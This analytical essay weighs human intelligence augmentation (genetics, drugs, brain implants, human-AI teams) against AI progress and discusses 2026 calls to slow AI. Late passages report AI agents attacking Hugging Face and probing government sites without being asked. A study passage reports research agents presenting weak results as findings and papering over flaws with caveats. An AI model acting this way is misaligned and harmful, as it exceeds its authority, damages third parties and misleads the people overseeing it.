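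There is some evidence that, within the normal range, higher polygenic scores continue to predict better results. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found a linear relationship, in which people three standard deviations above the average score did one to two standard deviations better on cognitive and educational measures as adults. Repeated selection would eventually produce scores far higher than anyone has, and nobody knows whether the relationship would still hold at those scores.

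The main obstacle is step 2. Japanese researchers made eggs from the skin cells of mice in 2016 and produced healthy pups, but nobody has done this in people. In 2025 a group in Oregon moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard about half of the chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 eggs grew into six-day-old embryos, all with the wrong chromosomes. Each attempt uses up a donated egg, so even a perfected version of this method would not provide an unlimited supply. Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, hopes to make eggs from blood cells, but its work is at an early stage. A 2024 copy of *Iterated embryo selection* gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells.

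### Gene editing

Editing would change variants directly, so parents would not be limited to those their embryos happened to inherit. In 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues, in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated that a small number of edits could greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases, though they expected the technology to take decades. In a reply published alongside it, Shai Carmi, Hank Greely and Kevin Mitchell called editing embryos to prevent disease unsafe and unproven.

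Intelligence would be harder to edit for than most diseases because common variants have such small effects. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits, all in the right places and without damage elsewhere. Editing also requires more knowledge than embryo selection. A variant that only sits near the causal one can still be used to choose between embryos, but changing it does nothing. Yudkowsky's claim that improvement requires understanding is therefore more convincing for editing than for selection.

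Medicine is a long way from 50 edits. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first children born from edited embryos. He had tried to disable a single gene to protect them from HIV, but the changes he made differed from the ones he intended, and he went to prison. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting one DNA letter in his liver cells. The treatment worked, but liver cells are among the easiest to reach, and any children he has will not inherit the change.

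The law treats embryo selection and embryo editing very differently. No US federal law prevents a company from ranking embryos by predicted IQ. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions, although *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that some patients had obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, a clause in American spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start such a pregnancy. Laws can change quickly once a technique works, but these restrictions make techniques harder to test.

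### Drugs

The evidence suggests that the drugs available today do little to enhance adults' thinking. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tasks by about a fifth of a standard deviation and modafinil by about an eighth. They detected no improvement from amphetamine. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people the harder task of choosing the most valuable set of objects that would fit in a knapsack. All three drugs made people try harder, but the quality of their effort fell, and people who had done better than average without a drug tended to do worse than average with one. In a German trial with chess players, modafinil and methylphenidate made the players think longer, so more of them ran out of time. A drug can usefully keep a tired surgeon awake without raising the limit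 of what a rested surgeon can do.

### How fast brain interfaces are

Brain interfaces also work in adults. In 1993 Vinge wrote that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million. Implants in people still carry well under 100 bits a second.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) counts about one bit of information for each letter of English text, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At that rate, an expert who types 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits a second. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with a motor nerve disease who had used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. He communicated at about 56 words a minute, or roughly 5 bits a second, and kept a full-time job.

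Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, reported in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second moving a cursor to targets on a screen. This rate depends on the number of possible targets and how quickly the user hits the right one, so it is not quite comparable with the figure for speech. Neuralink reported 21 trial participants in January 2026, two years after the first operation. Most rivals' trials are smaller. Synchron, which threads electrodes into the brain through a blood vessel, had tested its device in ten people by 2024.

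In 2025 the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second from implants in sheep. Its researchers played sounds to the sheep and identified them from the animals' brain activity. This shows how much information the electrodes can pick up, but it doesn't test how fast a brain can send deliberate choices, because the sheep only had to hear.

People might not be able to use a much faster output channel. Zheng and Meister found that human performance stays at around 10 bits a second in many tasks, including memorising shuffled cards, where hand speed is not the limit. If they are right, a perfect implant would bring a paralysed person up to the speed of a good typist, but no faster. Their figure depends on what counts as information, since a person may consider a great deal that never appears in the answer.

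Interfaces that send information into the brain have further to go. The closest thing to Vinge's optic connection may be PRIMA, a chip 2 millimetres wide that surgeons place under the retina. Special glasses send it an image, and its 378 pixels stimulate the remaining retinal cells. In a European trial that reported results in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year could see meaningfully better. Some people who had lost their central vision could read again, even though the chip carries little information. Even if every pixel switched on or off independently 30 times a second, it would carry only about 11,000 bits a second, about 1% of Vinge's figure.

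### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

All of these devices replace abilities lost to illness or injury. The most successful brain-related implant, the cochlear implant, has given hearing to around a million people, but their hearing is still worse than normal. Communicating at 56 words a minute is an enormous gain for a man who cannot speak, but a healthy researcher can already talk nearly three times as fast, without brain surgery.

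Memory is the most interesting exception. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They used a computer model to identify the patterns of activity that occurred when a patient remembered pictures correctly, then stimulated the same area with similar patterns. The patients' memory improved by about a third. But the study had very few patients, and because epilepsy often harms memory, the stimulation may have restored a damaged ability rather than improved a normal one.

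In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav considers whether interfaces could do as much for human thought as writing or the Internet did, but doubts that they would do more than speed up what people already do with a keyboard. A person who worked twice as fast would have a fixed advantage, which would disappear once the AI they worked with also doubled in speed, leaving the person as the slow part of the team. This objection is fair for interfaces that only speed up typing, but weaker for those that change how the brain itself works.

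In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen discusses adding artificial wiring between areas of one brain, or between two people's brains. About half of the human brain consists of long-distance wiring, compared with a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between areas is very important for intelligence. The neurons could learn to use the new links, so nobody would have to write software to interpret the signals. But he estimates that a major effect would need more than a million connections, while current implants have fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which is tolerable for a small implant but would be disastrous for one a thousand times larger. Linking two people might require a hundred times fewer connections, and he thinks it will probably be feasible soon, though he is unsure how much it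 would help.

### Stronger methods and the delay of a generation

Benson-Tilsen expects the greatest gains from genetics. He aims to produce many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. Existing genetic scores explain at least 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about one third. If a laboratory could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations, IQ should rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. He says several methods could do this, including editing stem cells and choosing the best whole chromosomes.

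The 50-point gain depends on the same linear trend continuing far beyond the range of living people, and on a correlation that is weaker when researchers compare siblings. Benson-Tilsen also says the numbers in his summary table are made up. But half that gain would still be much larger than anything companies sell now, and farmers have changed animals by comparable amounts.

He thinks that scoring is already good enough and that the main obstacle is epigenetic. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right ones to develop. A laboratory might produce a stem cell with an excellent genome and still be unable to turn it into a healthy child. Biologists don't yet fully understand which marks are necessary or how to restore them.

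After embryo selection, the child still has to grow up. A child conceived in late 2026 will turn 20 in 2047 and might finish a doctorate in about 2054. The oldest known children from polygenic screening are a little over five and will be in their mid-twenties in about 2045. If the first child from laboratory-made eggs were born in 2033, and clinics used repeated selection immediately, those children would turn 20 in 2053. More money could bring the birth forward, but it could do little to shorten the two decades that follow.

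Benson-Tilsen accepts this delay but replies that there is probably enough time, and that delaying AI helps only if people have a way out of the danger. His reply is reasonable if superhuman AI is decades away, or if governments hold it back, as some supporters of enhancement want. If AI keeps improving at anything like its recent pace, superhuman AI will arrive before the children grow up.

Treating adults would avoid the wait. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that gene editing in adult brains could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, enough to take an already outstanding scientist beyond anyone alive. But the treatment would have to reach very many brain cells without damaging their DNA. He also considers transplanting more than a hundred million neurons, which would require risky surgery and better laboratory-grown cells than anyone can make.

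*FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* points out that a key difficulty with weaker treatments for adults is finding a good reason to believe that they will raise general intelligence at all.

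## Whether people still add anything to capable machines

Better software helps adults without surgery or the delays of changing the brain. Its weakness as a route to superhuman intelligence is that the software may eventually do the whole job as well by itself. Tool augmentation is a separate path from AI only while a person with a machine outperforms the machine alone.

### Measuring the human contribution

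The human contribution is the team's performance minus the machine's:

human contribution = P(person + machine) − P(machine)

People who praise a tool usually compare a person using it with an unaided person, which measures what the machine contributes. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, calls the gain over the unaided person "augmentation" and uses "synergy" for a team that outperforms both the person and the machine working alone.

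Suppose a person and a machine do the same job for four years, and an examiner marks the results out of 100. These numbers are invented:

| Year | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Gain over the person | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 0 |

By year 4 the person adds nothing to what the machine can do alone. Anyone who compared the team only with the unaided person would miss this, because the team still improves every year. The person's contribution can also become negative. If the machine scored 95 in year 5 and the person sometimes overruled it wrongly, the team might score 93, which would be its best result so far but still worse than the machine's.

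Good and Licklider both expected the partnership to be temporary, so a falling contribution would not have surprised them.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess has the longest record of human-computer teams. Vinge imagined computer-assisted tournaments in his novel *The Peace War* (1984). In June 1998 Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue the year before, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first "advanced chess" match. Each player had an hour per game and a computer with a chess engine, a program that analyses positions. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The engines had apparently cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation.

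In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people enter with any mixture of players and computers. Several grandmasters competed with engines, but the winners were two American amateurs, playing as ZackS, who were very good at running several engines at once. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines could make up for weaker chess.

The organisers held eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that a "centaur", a person and a machine playing together, consistently took first place, even though engines were already superhuman. This is nearly right, but *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists the April 2006 winner as Zor-Champ, an entry by the chess computer Hydra. Even so, the results are good evidence that people could still improve on engines at the time.

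The advantage did not last. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much benefit in adding a person. Kasparov had written in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, that computers' superiority over people had "always been just a matter of time", but in 2017 he still believed that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines. In a large freestyle tournament that year, an engine came first and the best centaur third, though one tournament is a small sample.

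### What draws can hide

Correspondence chess is the best place to look for a human contribution today, because players may use engines freely and can think about a move for days. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes how the game has changed in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 1996, when public engines were too weak to matter much, he won a North American tournament with nine more wins than losses. In the world championship final he won, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, as a poster pointed out in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

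The next final had been even less eventful by late November 2023, with 55 draws and most games still in progress, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, another forum discussion. One poster thought the only win might come from somebody miscopying the engine's move.

Edwards thinks he still contributed something. He told American Chess Magazine (2023) that players must give up favourite openings that engines rate as inferior. With White, he looks for fixed pawn structures that allow long, slow manoeuvring, even when the engine rates the position as exactly equal. This is a sensible way to reach positions where an opponent's engine might go wrong. Fischer, in *A 30 month tournament*, argues that the continuing success of certain players proves that they do more than copy moves. But their success could also come from faster computers or more patience, and the championships include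 no engine playing alone with the same hardware and time to compare them with.

Draws also make any human contribution hard to detect. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If two engines already play almost perfectly, a person who slightly improves one of them will still draw. According to The Spectator, the main engine championship starts games from risky, unbalanced positions because there would otherwise be too few wins. Correspondence results therefore show only that people rarely change the outcome, and they may still improve some moves.

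### A partner who is sometimes right

To test whether a weaker player can help a stronger one, Shoresh and Loewenstein built teams from two chess programs. Maia imitates strong human amateurs, while Leela learned by playing against itself. When the two recommended different moves, a "manager" program chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against another chess program, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a draw.

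When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, they averaged 0.40 and 0.35 points a game on their own. A manager that was a chess expert raised the team's average to about 0.50, which was surprisingly low given that the expert would have averaged 0.94 playing alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as if it, rather than weaker players, would play the rest of the game. A manager that had learned only which player to trust in which positions did slightly better, at 0.54. An "oracle" that could simulate exactly how the opponent would reply did best, at 0.80.

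They then made Leela stronger and left Maia as it was. After the first increase, the realistic managers still gained a little by sometimes following Maia's suggestions. At the higher levels, only the oracle still gained. Maia still sometimes suggested a better move than Leela, but no realistic manager could tell when.

Human contributions may usually end because people can't tell when to overrule a much better machine, even when they know something it doesn't. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* adds that, as the machine improves, a person has fewer chances to correct a bad move but as many as before to spoil a good one.

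People can also learn from machines and then play without them. In an experiment described in the review, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on similar positions. The teaching improved the players but did not improve AlphaZero.

### A hundred experiments on other tasks

Outside chess, the most useful evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from reading medical images to spotting fake reviews.

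On average, human-machine teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two members alone by 0.23, or about 3.5 points on an IQ scale. Judging only by the measured results, it would usually have been better to use the stronger member alone.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 of a standard deviation. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens:

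| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |

People who were good at identifying the birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong. With the reviews, people did only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for rejecting the AI's advice and sometimes rejected it when it was right. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results are less informative about teams in which the AI makes the final decision or each member does a separate part of the job.

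*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, also showed signs of a gain, though the sample was small and the gain could have been chance. Either finding might have meant that newer AI systems were better partners.

So far this hope has not come true. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers, all on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 of a standard deviation, but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is much less certain. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments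 also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not explain the better results.

AI agents searched for these papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the authors checked 30 papers at each stage. The study was therefore itself a collaboration between people and AI, and like most such collaborations, it has no comparison with the AI working unsupervised.

### Programmers

Most research on programmers also doesn't test the machine working alone. In July 2025, METR reported a randomised trial with 16 developers who knew their projects well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected to be 24% faster. Afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster, so a programmer's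 own impression is poor evidence of how much a tool helps.

METR ran a follow-up with newer tools, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the original trial were now about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were compatible with no effect. Many developers had refused to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The sample therefore probably left out the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought the real gain was likely larger.

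A slowdown with AI in 2025 suggests that developers were contributing nearly everything of value, since they worked faster without it. A speedup doesn't show that people contribute little, because it could occur whether they are still essential or merely approve what the machine produces.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which of these is happening. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to use AI to double output, which he measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually check before accepting). The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Developers chose when to start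 using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before.

One explanation is that human review had been adding little. Another is that the damage takes longer to appear, in the form of security holes and code that nobody will be able to maintain, which a count of reversed changes misses. The researchers consider their results evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. The developers were also still deciding what to build, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the value of those decisions.

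The same shift is visible in projects that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. The true share must be higher, because much AI use leaves no trace. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, but less than 30% of those by "fleet operators", whose work showed the heaviest automation. This group's review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had these tools, so part of the difference comes from the people rather than the tools.

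### Research without a researcher

Programming is only part of research. To test the rest, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the researcher. They found two papers that human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The test went as follows:

1. The team gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, but not the method or the findings.
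2. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.
3. It planned the research, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote a paper.
4. The original authors graded the paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults in time to fix them, but the agents mostly added caveats instead. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

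On these two questions, people contributed a great deal, especially in judging whether a result was good enough. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The result describes the human contribution in mid-2026, and companies have since released stronger models, so it doesn't show how long that contribution will last.

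The companies themselves report faster progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. People and the system completed those tasks together, and nobody knows how many the system would have completed alone.

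Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figure rests partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models of who was leading. Neither company's figures come from an outside check, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead.

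Even reliable figures of this kind would measure AI's share of the work, not how much people add to the result. A director may do 1% of the work on a film and still determine whether it is any good, while someone could spend all day approving an AI's decisions without improving any of them.

### When AI helps to build the next AI

A team of researchers who use this year's AI to build next year's is still the hardest case to classify, because their work is both tool augmentation and AI improving AI. In *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence*, Conant (1972) already hoped that computers would become a major aid to discovery, and listed smaller and faster computer components among the things they might help discover.

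Augmentation came first in use here, although the tool was itself an AI. "Augmentation" is the better label if people are doing the essential part of the work, and "AI" is better if the machine is. The two classifications make different predictions about what will happen if something changes:

| Change | If people are doing the essential part | If the AI is doing the essential part |
|---|---|---|
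| Better researchers use the same model | Progress speeds up a lot | Progress speeds up only a little |
| The same researchers get a better model | They soon run short of time to direct and check it | Progress speeds up almost as much as the model improves |
| The researchers check less of the work | Results get worse | Results stay about the same |
| The researchers leave | Progress nearly stops | Progress continues |

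The evidence is mixed because research consists of different jobs. Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers (last row) suggest that augmentation better describes how experiments are chosen and results judged. AI fits better for writing code, judging by the software company's steady rate of reversed changes (third row), though this is a rather crude measure.

Researchers tried to separate the effect of new models from the effect of developers getting used to AI. Output rose after each new model came out, but it rose just as much after a fictitious release date that the researchers had inserted as a check. They therefore could not tell whether the increase came from the people or the models.

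A sensible rule is to count the parts of AI research where removing the people would make the results worse as augmentation, and the other parts as AI. The boundary can move without any change in job titles. Judging whether the results are worse also requires the right goal. The rules of chess define winning, but in research somebody has to decide which questions are worth answering, and that person is still needed even if a machine scores perfectly on the wrong question.

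This rule also allows for a period when a team of people and AI exceeds the best unaided people at research but the AI alone does not. Augmentation would then come first in that sense as well, though perhaps only briefly. In chess, a machine beat the world champion before the first advanced chess match was held, and teams then kept a clear lead over engines for perhaps a decade. Research has no single score and its problems keep changing, so people may remain useful for longer than they did in chess.

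## Proposals to make augmentation come first

Which technology comes first also depends on what people choose to fund, delay or forbid. In a 2002 paper on the risk of human extinction, Nick Bostrom recommended making these choices deliberately, a policy he called differential technological development. Governments and funders would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, they might pay for better vaccines now and discourage research that would make it easier to build a virus.

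In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers the objection that people will eventually develop every possible technology. He argues that the order would still matter a great deal, for example whether a vaccine arrives before the virus.

Speeding up a technology is usually easier than slowing it down. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, a small group with enough money can speed up research by itself, while slowing a technology takes the cooperation of most people and stopping it may take everyone's. People who want augmentation to come first would therefore prefer to fund augmentation without trying to slow AI, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this would work.

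### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2008 he said he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented people built a friendly AI before anyone built another kind, but he refused to rely on enhancement because that plan would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI. He argued that working on friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm if AI proved much harder than enhancement, whereas waiting for enhancement could be fatal if AI proved easier.

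By 2025 he wanted the world to stop developing more powerful AI and spend much more on enhancing people. He and Soares explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They think alignment (giving an AI goals that are good for people) is probably solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near a solution and could not tell if they had one.

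Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers with alchemists. Alchemists repeatedly convinced themselves that they knew how to turn lead into gold, even though knowing ought to feel different from merely being convinced. Their mistakes did little harm to others, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mistake about superintelligence to kill everybody. They want researchers who are one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, notice when they are rationalising, and no longer expect an idea to work when it won't.

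Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic about what unaided people can do. He also asks less of enhancement than in 2008, when he was discussing people who might become superintelligent themselves. He still doubts that enhancement will arrive in time by itself, which he saw in 2008 as a reason to keep working on friendly AI and now sees as a reason to halt AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say the first step is to shut down the AI companies, because the enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve the problem. They are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and want people to explore other options too.

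AI companies also hope to hand alignment over to something more intelligent, namely their own AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They argue that people come "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest have much the same social instincts as everyone else. This is an advantage, but checking would still be difficult, because ordinary people would have to decide whether to let the enhanced researchers switch on a machine whose design only those researchers understood.

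### Whether enhanced people would speed up AI

A more intelligent population would also include more intelligent AI developers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, considers this problem in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and an X-risk is a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) He begins with what philosophers call a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising it would probably help.

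Benson-Tilsen admits this is not really a proof. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he collects the arguments against his own position, he points out that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a large change in human intelligence in either direction might weaken them, including the ones that could regulate AI.

His better argument is that extra intelligence should help alignment more than it helps AI development in general. Developers who want to build a powerful AI of any sort can use trial and error, but a safe superintelligence has to work the first time, so its designers must rely more on theory and foresight.

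The second essay gives reasons to expect the opposite. AI developers can run many experiments in parallel, and a new idea often combines with several older ones. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments, and each researcher has to understand most of the known difficulties before starting. Adding many fairly clever people would therefore mostly speed up AI, while alignment needs a few extremely clever ones. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe every objection he lists, though he says some give him real pause. This objection should worry anyone who hopes that today's embryo selection will help, since embryo selection offers many children a few IQ points each.

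Even an equal benefit to both would not be enough. Suppose ordinary researchers need A years to solve alignment and C years to build a superintelligence, and enhancement makes alignment research *a* times as fast and AI development *c* times as fast. Alignment comes first only if A/*a* is less than C/*c*, or in other words if:

*a*/*c* > A/C

In a hypothetical example where alignment would take 40 years and superintelligence 10, doubling the speed of both would reduce these to 20 and 5, and superintelligence would still come first. For alignment to come first, enhancement would have to speed it up more than four times as much as it speeds up AI development. The example is also favorable to enhancement because it assumes that enhanced researchers are available today.

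Benson-Tilsen hopes that enhanced people will make better choices about what to work on. In the first essay, he suggests that smarter AI researchers would see the danger more easily, and that others would find it harder to ignore a warning from people who were obviously more intelligent and better informed. He also thinks that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to build an AI to do it.

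A commenter on the second essay objected that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are doing anything about the danger from AI. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but many of the people who build the most powerful AI systems are also very clever and have heard the warnings. Enhanced children would hear the same warnings and have the same financial incentive to build AI.

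### Who would be enhanced

Vinge feared that people's competitive instincts would make an augmented elite "rather sinister". He suggested that a mind built from scratch might be far more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

The AI systems of 2026 give only limited support to this hope. In July, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes the swarm as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened there too. Developers train these systems on human writing rather than building minds from nothing, so the systems may have picked up some of the habits Vinge wanted to leave behind.

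Yudkowsky and Soares think it is reasonable to worry that enhanced people might seize power. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because he considers picking the recipients impractical and ethically fraught. He argues that if everyone had access, the well-meaning majority would also become better at restraining a dangerous minority.

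It would be hard to follow both pieces of advice, because enhancing only altruists creates an elite, though perhaps a benevolent one, while open access gives up control over who benefits. Selecting for altruism also works only for adults, because embryos have no past behaviour to judge. The most powerful methods, if they ever work, will probably start with embryos.

### Sanity and consent

The modest enhancement that Yudkowsky now recommends is less likely to drive people mad than the extreme changes he discussed in 2008. But nobody has yet been one or two steps smarter than von Neumann, so nobody knows whether it is safe. Doctors could find out by enhancing one generation slightly and waiting for it to grow up before enhancing the next one further. Another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay estimated that this would take about 50 years, but admitted that the figure was little more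 than a guess.

Unlike an adult, an embryo can't agree to take such a risk. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that people whose parents had chosen their genes might be unable to see their lives as entirely their own. The usual reply is that nobody consents to their genes or upbringing. That reply works well for parents who simply want a healthy or clever child, but less well for a programme that produces children to solve a problem its founders found too hard.

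Benson-Tilsen notes that parents who use enhancement might be inclined to enlist their children in their causes. He has reckless technology in mind, but the concern also applies to parents who want their children to save the world from AI. An enhanced child might prefer another career, such as playing the violin, and a decent programme would have to allow that.

### The calls for slower AI in 2026

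All of these proposals depend on AI arriving late enough for augmentation to come first, and in 2026 some of the companies building AI began to discuss slowing down. In July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for preparations in case a slowdown became necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became more alarmed as they learned about the attack on Hugging Face.

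OpenAI then interrupted some training of its newest models for about two weeks, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports. In September it paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

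In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. He did not want to halt training, but he thought a short delay had become useful because researchers could now study models capable of deception and cyberattacks, which the models of 2023 were not.

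Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. In September, it had promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and OpenAI had made the same promise.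 Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is fully keeping it.

### Months against decades

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how much time such measures would gain before the full automation of AI research and before the automation of nearly all white-collar work. His figures for the waiting periods, which he stresses are very uncertain, assume that companies apply the waiting periods throughout the run-up to these milestones. The Project's own proposal, *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

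| Measure | Delay to AI |
|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
| Slowdown that Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years |
| Agreement in *AI 2040* | 10 years |

If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as in the scenario, people would have to delay it by 17 years just for a child conceived in late 2026 to turn 20 first. Two extra years would cover less than an eighth of that delay, and the agreement between the United States and China would cover only a little more than half.

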